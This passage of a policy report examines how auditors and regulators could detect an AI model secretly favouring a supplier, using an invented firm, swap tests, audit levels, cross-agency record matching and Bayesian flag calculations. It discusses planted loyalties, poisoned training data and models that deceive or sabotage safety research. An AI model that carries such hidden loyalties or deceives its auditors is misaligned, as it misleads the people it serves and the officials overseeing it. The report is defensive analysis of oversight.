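Audits of commercial models have mainly looked for problems other than hidden interests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. Anthropic reported that its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in a comparison model. Publishing an unfavourable result gives a developer some credibility, but a county cannot learn from an overall score whether the model favours a particular supplier.

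### What different auditors can establish

An outside tester can narrow down the source of a preference by running the same swap test in several places. In this invented example, the numbers are how often the tool picks the sensor maker in 1,000 tenders:

| Where the tester runs the test | If the operator's instructions are the cause | If the model is the cause | If many models share the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
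| Calder's own account | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| An ordinary account with the same model | 500 | 620 | 620 |
| Another developer's model | 500 | 500 | 620 |

The result in the last column would suggest a bias learned from text that many developers use. The result in the middle column is ambiguous, because a planted loyalty, a goal that emerged in training or an unintended bias could produce it.

Training data can help separate these explanations. An auditor with access to it could check whether the sensor maker's manuals are unusually common, or whether somebody added examples in which the model recommends that company's products. The developer can also trace who added any such examples, when, and on whose instructions.

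| Who investigates | What they can establish | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tester | Whether the tool favours a name they tried, and by how much | The reason, and any name they did not try |
| Auditor with access to training data | Whether the data could explain the preference | Data, models or instructions that the developer did not provide |
| Developer | Who changed the data or the instructions, and which customers received each version | Changes that its own staff concealed |

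The developer has the most evidence but also the strongest interest in a reassuring answer. An outsider can at least check the result of a swap test by repeating it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. It proposes four levels of audit. The lowest lasts a few weeks or months, relies heavily on the company's own statements and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next takes months and might cost $1 million or more. It includes samples of training records, some training data, staff interviews and a check that the audited model is the one customers use. The top two levels would give auditors access to all of a company's models and training data, and the highest is meant to detect deliberate deception. Neither of these two levels was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

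Even these audits might miss Calder's problem. They would test for models that pursue the wrong goal, but Brundage and colleagues left gradual changes to the economy out of their design. A county that wanted to know whether a model favoured one supplier would probably have to ask for that test specifically.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting an auditor's access. Training data and methods are commercially valuable, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law restricts who may see some data, and export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without its safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that technical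 information poses the greatest security risk of any information an auditor might want, but that withholding it removes any assurance about the model itself.

The conflict may be less severe for a question as narrow as Calder's. At the developer's office, an auditor could search the training data for the sensor maker's name and leave with only counts and a few redacted records. Companies use similar arrangements in mergers, when a separate team examines confidential files and reports only its conclusions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

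Operators' instructions raise a separate problem, because they may contain the trade secrets of the developer's customers. An auditor might need the consent of both the developer and the customer to find out whether someone had told Calder's model to recommend a partner's equipment.

Most audits are voluntary, although EU rules have required independent audits of ChatGPT since the European Commission designated it a very large search engine in August 2026. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should, like financial auditors, draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

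## Combining records across agencies and following up a warning

An auditor needs a reason to test Calder's model for a preference, and no single agency's records provide much of one. The securities regulator, the lobbying register and the county each have one piece of the pattern, and the change of warehouse operator appears only in Calder's own invoices. Someone would have to compare the records to notice that the same sensor maker benefited every time.

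AI regulators have a similar difficulty. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a "many-hands problem", in which developers, the companies that build products on their models, customers and toolmakers each know only part of what an agent does. They suggest that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, or another central body could pool the information that authorities already collect under the AI Act. That would help officials understand AI systems, but it would not add records of share trades, bids or lobbying.

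Britain relies mostly on its existing regulators to oversee AI. Four of them, covering communications, competition, data protection and finance, set up a forum in 2020 to share good practice and avoid duplication, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). None of the four runs public procurement or the lobbying register.

### Matching one company across several databases

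Joining records is easy when every database uses the same company number. In the United States they mostly use different ones:

| Record | Usual identifier |
|---|---|
| Securities filings | A number that the SEC assigns to each filer |
| Federal contracts | The government's Unique Entity ID |
| County contracts | Often the county's own supplier number |
| Lobbying reports | Numbers that the House and Senate assign |
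| Payroll and tax | The Employer Identification Number |

The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 requires the main US federal financial regulators to adopt a common identifier for companies, but it does not cover lobbying or procurement. The EU has a common identifier for companies in its national business registers, and UK agencies can use the Companies House number.

Without a shared company ID number, an analyst has to match records by name and address. "Calder Provisions Inc." in one database may be "Calder Prov." in another, and a subsidiary may bid while its parent lobbies. Joining three databases takes two matches per company, so if each match is right 95% of the time, about one combined file in ten will contain another company's records. These errors can produce a false warning or hide a valid one.

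The databases also lack a field for the AI model a company uses. Hadfield (2026) notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the US has no registration system specifically for AI, whereas China registers algorithms and chatbots. She and two colleagues have proposed a confidential government register of the most advanced models. Developers would disclose a model's size, the sources of its training data and what they know about its risks. Commercial customers would face penalties for not checking that a model was registered, and their software might have to check each time it used the model.

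Hadfield wants to show officials what they may need to regulate. But if the government logged those checks, it would also have a list of which companies use which model, information that most of the screens lack.

### What the law allows agencies to share

Anybody can do a rough first screen by combining public records of contract awards, lobbying reports and large shareholdings. The European Commission goes further for projects the EU funds. Its Arachne tool combines records of contracts and contractors with commercial data on companies' owners and directors, then calculates risk scores.

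Confidential records are harder to join, mainly because of laws on business secrets and rules that limit the use of information to the purpose for which an agency collected it. Privacy law is less of an obstacle because the US Privacy Act and the EU's data-protection rules protect people, not companies, though the files will also contain the names of managers and lobbyists.

| | What restricts sharing | What permits it |
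|---|---|---|
| **US** | Officials commit a crime if they disclose confidential business information without legal authority | The SEC can give files to other agencies that show a need and promise confidentiality |
| **UK** | Separate laws restrict what the financial and competition regulators may disclose | Both laws list exceptions, and a 2017 act lets public bodies share data to combat fraud against the public sector |
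| **EU** | The Commission may use evidence from a competition inquiry only for the purpose for which it obtained it | National competition authorities and the Commission can exchange evidence with one another |

Some US records have extra legal protection against sharing. Federal courts have held that the Federal Trade Commission cannot give companies' merger filings even to state attorneys general without the companies' consent. Congress tightened the secrecy of tax records in 1976, after the Nixon White House had sought its opponents' records. A March 2025 executive order directed agencies to share unclassified records more freely, but it cannot override these laws.

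Many of the exceptions apply only when an offence is suspected. Calder has committed no fraud, so the UK's anti-fraud power would not help an official who wanted to compare its bids with its lobbying. Agencies could avoid part of the problem by sharing only their flags and not the underlying files, although they might still need legal authority to share the flags.

### How much three flags are worth

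Combining flags can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose, as in the first example of a screen, that 10 of 10,000 companies are affected, and that screens of trading, lobbying and bidding each have 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Each screen is then 18 times as likely to flag an affected company as an unaffected one (90% divided by 5%), a number called the likelihood ratio.

Before any screen, the odds that a company is affected are 1 to 999. Each independent flag multiplies the odds by 18:

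odds after *k* flags = (1 / 999) × 18<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Independent flags | Odds | Probability that the company is affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 85% |

Among the 10,000 companies, about seven affected ones and one unaffected one would have all three flags. Requiring all three flags lowers statistical power, because about three of the ten affected companies would be missed by at least one screen.

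Passing a screen also counts as evidence. If a company has two flags but passes the third screen, its probability of being affected is about 3%, not 24%. An investigator who ignores the screens a company passed will be far too suspicious.

### When the flags share a cause

The 85% figure depends on the flags being independent, and often they won't be. A large company trades, bids and lobbies more than a small one, so all three screens are more likely to flag it.

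Suppose that 10% of companies are large, and that each screen wrongly flags 41% of the unaffected large companies but only 1% of the unaffected small ones. The overall false-positive rate is still 5%, so each screen looks as good as before when tested alone. But three flags now mean much less:

| Flags | Probability if flags are independent | Probability if company size affects all three |
|---|---|---|
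| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 24% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 85% | 9.6% |

The second flag multiplies the odds by 2.7 instead of 18, and the third by only 2.2. The number of unaffected companies with all three flags would be about 69 instead of one.

An agency can correct for size by calculating separate false-positive rates for large and small companies. If affected companies are equally common in both groups and equally easy to catch, a small company with two flags is about 89% likely to be affected, while a large one with three flags is only about 1% likely. Ranking companies by number of flags alone would wrongly place the large company higher.

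The use of a popular AI model is harder to correct for. Companies that follow the same good advice could trigger flags by buying the same shares, asking for the same rule and submitting similar bids, even if nobody had slanted the model. Comparing those companies only with each other would remove these flags, but it would also hide a real slant.

An agency can measure the overlap by running the screens on records from before companies began to use AI models, when any flags must have other causes. If each screen flags 5% of companies, two independent screens should both flag about 0.25% of them. In the example with large companies, both would flag 1.7%, so the agency would know not to multiply by 18 twice. This check would miss causes that appeared only later, including the models' popularity.

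### From a flag to an inspection

Hadfield and Koh point out that regulators routinely obtain confidential information. Inspectors enter drug factories, tax authorities demand accounts, and antitrust officials subpoena commercial records. There, lawmakers had already decided what companies must do and therefore what officials may demand. But they write that governments "do not know if and how they should regulate" AI. Calder presents a further problem, because buying one maker's sensors on a model's advice breaks no duty that an inspector could check.

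An investigation should therefore begin by testing innocent explanations, which an agency can do with its own records and public ones. For example, an insurer may require the sensors, or the maker may have cut its prices. Dates are especially useful because if Calder was already buying these sensors before it adopted the model, the model cannot have started the pattern.

If the pattern is still unexplained, the agency should next request the advice logs for the flagged decisions and for a few similar ones that were not flagged. It should tell the company to preserve its logs before asking about their contents. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI companies may manipulate the information they share, as financial firms tend to game stress tests. The agency should therefore compare the client's logs with the developer's copies where both exist.

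Investigators can test the model next, or sooner if the logs no longer exist. The test result does not depend on Calder's size, so it adds more evidence than another flag would. Suppose a company with three overlapping flags has a 9.6% chance of being affected. If a model test with 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate found a preference for the sensor maker, that chance would rise to about 90%. The result would also be relevant to the forty other companies.

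Inspection of the company or the developer comes last, because it is the most intrusive step. The powers available for these steps differ:

| Step | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand advice logs | The FTC can order companies to report on their business, and the SEC can examine registered investment advisers' records | The competition authority can demand documents for a market study | The Commission can demand documents for a sector inquiry |
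| Test the model | Officials can use an ordinary account, but no federal law requires developers to give them deeper access | Developers give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily | The AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models |
| Enter premises | A search warrant requires probable cause that a crime took place | The competition authority must suspect an infringement | The Commission can inspect companies during a sector inquiry |

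Agencies can use several of these powers without suspecting an offence, so the powers are well suited to investigating lawful influence. In January 2008 the European Commission opened an inquiry into the drug industry with surprise inspections, although it did not suspect the companies of specific wrongdoing. The closest US equivalent is the FTC's power to order reports. But the FTC generally needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies, so it could not quickly question all 41.

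Warnings about lobbying are the hardest to follow up. The House and Senate officials who keep the US lobbying register can ask a lobbyist to correct a report and can refer the case to a federal prosecutor, but they cannot demand chat logs. A county can usually write access to advice logs into its contracts, though it would have to do so before Calder bids.

The AI Act gives authorities some of the broadest powers to examine AI itself. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, national authorities can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without warning and, under certain conditions, read source code. The strongest of these powers apply to high-risk systems, which include hiring tools but not trading or procurement tools, so Calder's hiring would be easier to investigate than its bid. The duties on high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on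 the type of system. A system's risk category can also be uncertain. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not settle the category of nearly 40%.

Using these powers takes skilled staff. The AI Office had about 125 employees in six units in late 2025. Its senior technical staff earned $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR, a private organisation that tests AI models. Gardhouse and colleagues also found no clear plan for how the AI Office would obtain the computing power that such tests need.

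### Indicators for the whole economy

Following up individual companies could miss a gradual change that affects all of them. Kulveit and colleagues propose economy-wide indicators of how much influence people still have. Official statistics cover few of them, and mostly indirectly:

| Proposed indicator | Closest existing measure |
|---|---|
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Surveys of AI use, including the Bank of England's on the autonomy of agents in finance |
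| Spending by AI without supervision | No regular official figures |
| AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | Labour's share of GDP, and planned figures for investment in AI software |
| Share of widely read or watched content that AI creates | Researchers' estimates for particular kinds of text |
| AI's part in lobbying, lawmaking and financial regulation | Researchers' estimates of AI-written text in official documents |
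| Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it | Occasional academic studies |

The US Census Bureau and the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, regularly ask companies whether they use AI. The answers do not distinguish a company that uses a model to tidy its emails from one like Calder. Asking how often managers reject a model's recommendations would be more useful. But a low rejection rate could mean either that managers have stopped checking the advice or that the advice is good. A company could find out which by adding a few deliberately poor recommendations and counting how many its managers reject. It would need to cancel any they approved.

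Unsupervised spending should be easier to measure. Card networks have begun to offer payment credentials made for AI agents, so they could report how much agents spend using those credentials. The totals would leave out spending by agents that use an ordinary card in a person's name, and purchases like Calder's that a person approves.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people make decisions from AI that replaces their influence, or at what point the loss of that influence becomes critical. A rising indicator would therefore be a reason to investigate, much as a flag on a company would be.

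### Agents that obey the law

It might be better to build AI agents that need less monitoring. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes roles should obey the law and refuse illegal orders. They are most confident about requiring this in government, where immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits. The government could deploy an agent only after it passed a test of whether it obeys the law. They are unsure what requirements private companies should have to meet before deploying agents.

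They argue for prevention partly because detection is weak. Illegal conduct may be hard to find after deployment, especially if agents learn to deceive. Proving what caused the harm is also hard, and a company may have too little money to pay damages. Agents that reliably obeyed the law would also give the police fewer reasons to search people's private data.

But a law-following agent at Calder could recommend the same warehouse, shares, bid and lobbying campaign, because all of them are legal. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that obeying the law is always enough, and they expect AI agents will need new laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes compliance with the law as a "lower bound".

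An agent's influence can also change the law. Kolt argues that aligning AI with human law becomes harder once AI systems help to write it. If Calder's campaign succeeded, every law-following agent in the food industry, working as designed, would have to recommend sensors that met the new temperature rule.

Prevention could still help with a secret loyalty. Human agents generally owe their principals a duty of loyalty, and Kolt and colleagues include agency law among the laws that AI systems could follow. If Calder's model had to meet that duty, it could not secretly steer purchases to benefit the sensor maker. The duty would be less useful against a bias that nobody chose, since the model would have no second principal to disclose. A law could also require agents to keep logs of their advice and disclose known conflicts of interest. Agents that obeyed it would make investigations much easier,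 but investigators would still have to find the ones that did not.

### The dangers of looking and of not looking

A government that joined records of trading, lobbying, bidding and hiring would have a detailed file on every company and many executives. Officials could use it to punish a business for opposing a bill, and companies might stop lobbying to avoid a flag. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct a market can leave people more dependent on the state, which may also stop serving them. Adding a log of which AI models each company uses would increase that danger.

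Agencies can reduce the risk by hiding companies' identities until there is a reason to reveal them. Each agency would replace company numbers with codes made using a secret key, then send only the codes and flags to a separate office. Without the key, a computer could try every company number and match each one to its code. The office would count each company's flags and ask an independent reviewer to approve identifying those above a threshold. In the example with overlapping flags, this would identify about 76 of the 10,000 companies, and seven of those 76 would be affected.

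If each follow-up cost $20,000, the 76 follow-ups would cost about $1.5 million, or $209,000 for each affected company. If the flags were independent, the cost per affected company would be about $23,000. To justify the expense, a regulator would have to believe that the average case did more harm than it cost to find, so it makes sense to spend money on separating the causes of flags before opening investigations.

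Some flagged companies will be good at what they do. US antitrust law does not punish a company for winning customers with a better product, and the sensor maker may have done that. Even among companies with three independent flags, about one in seven would be unaffected. Penalties would therefore be the wrong response to a pattern of lawful decisions. A county could instead rewrite a specification so that rival sensors qualify, publish the conflict of interest, or ask a different model for a second opinion before it renews the contract.

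Doing nothing is also risky, because contracts, rules and hires are slow to undo. By the time a slant shows up in prices or failures, competitors may have left the market.

An agency that never checks also cannot learn how common the problem is, and every probability in these calculations depends on that rate. It could estimate the rate by auditing companies at random, as the Government Accountability Office already does with lobbying reports. If a reliable audit of 1,000 companies found none affected, the agency could be 95% confident that the base rate was below about 0.3%. It could rule out the rate of one in a thousand used here, with the same confidence, if it audited about 3,000 companies and again found none.
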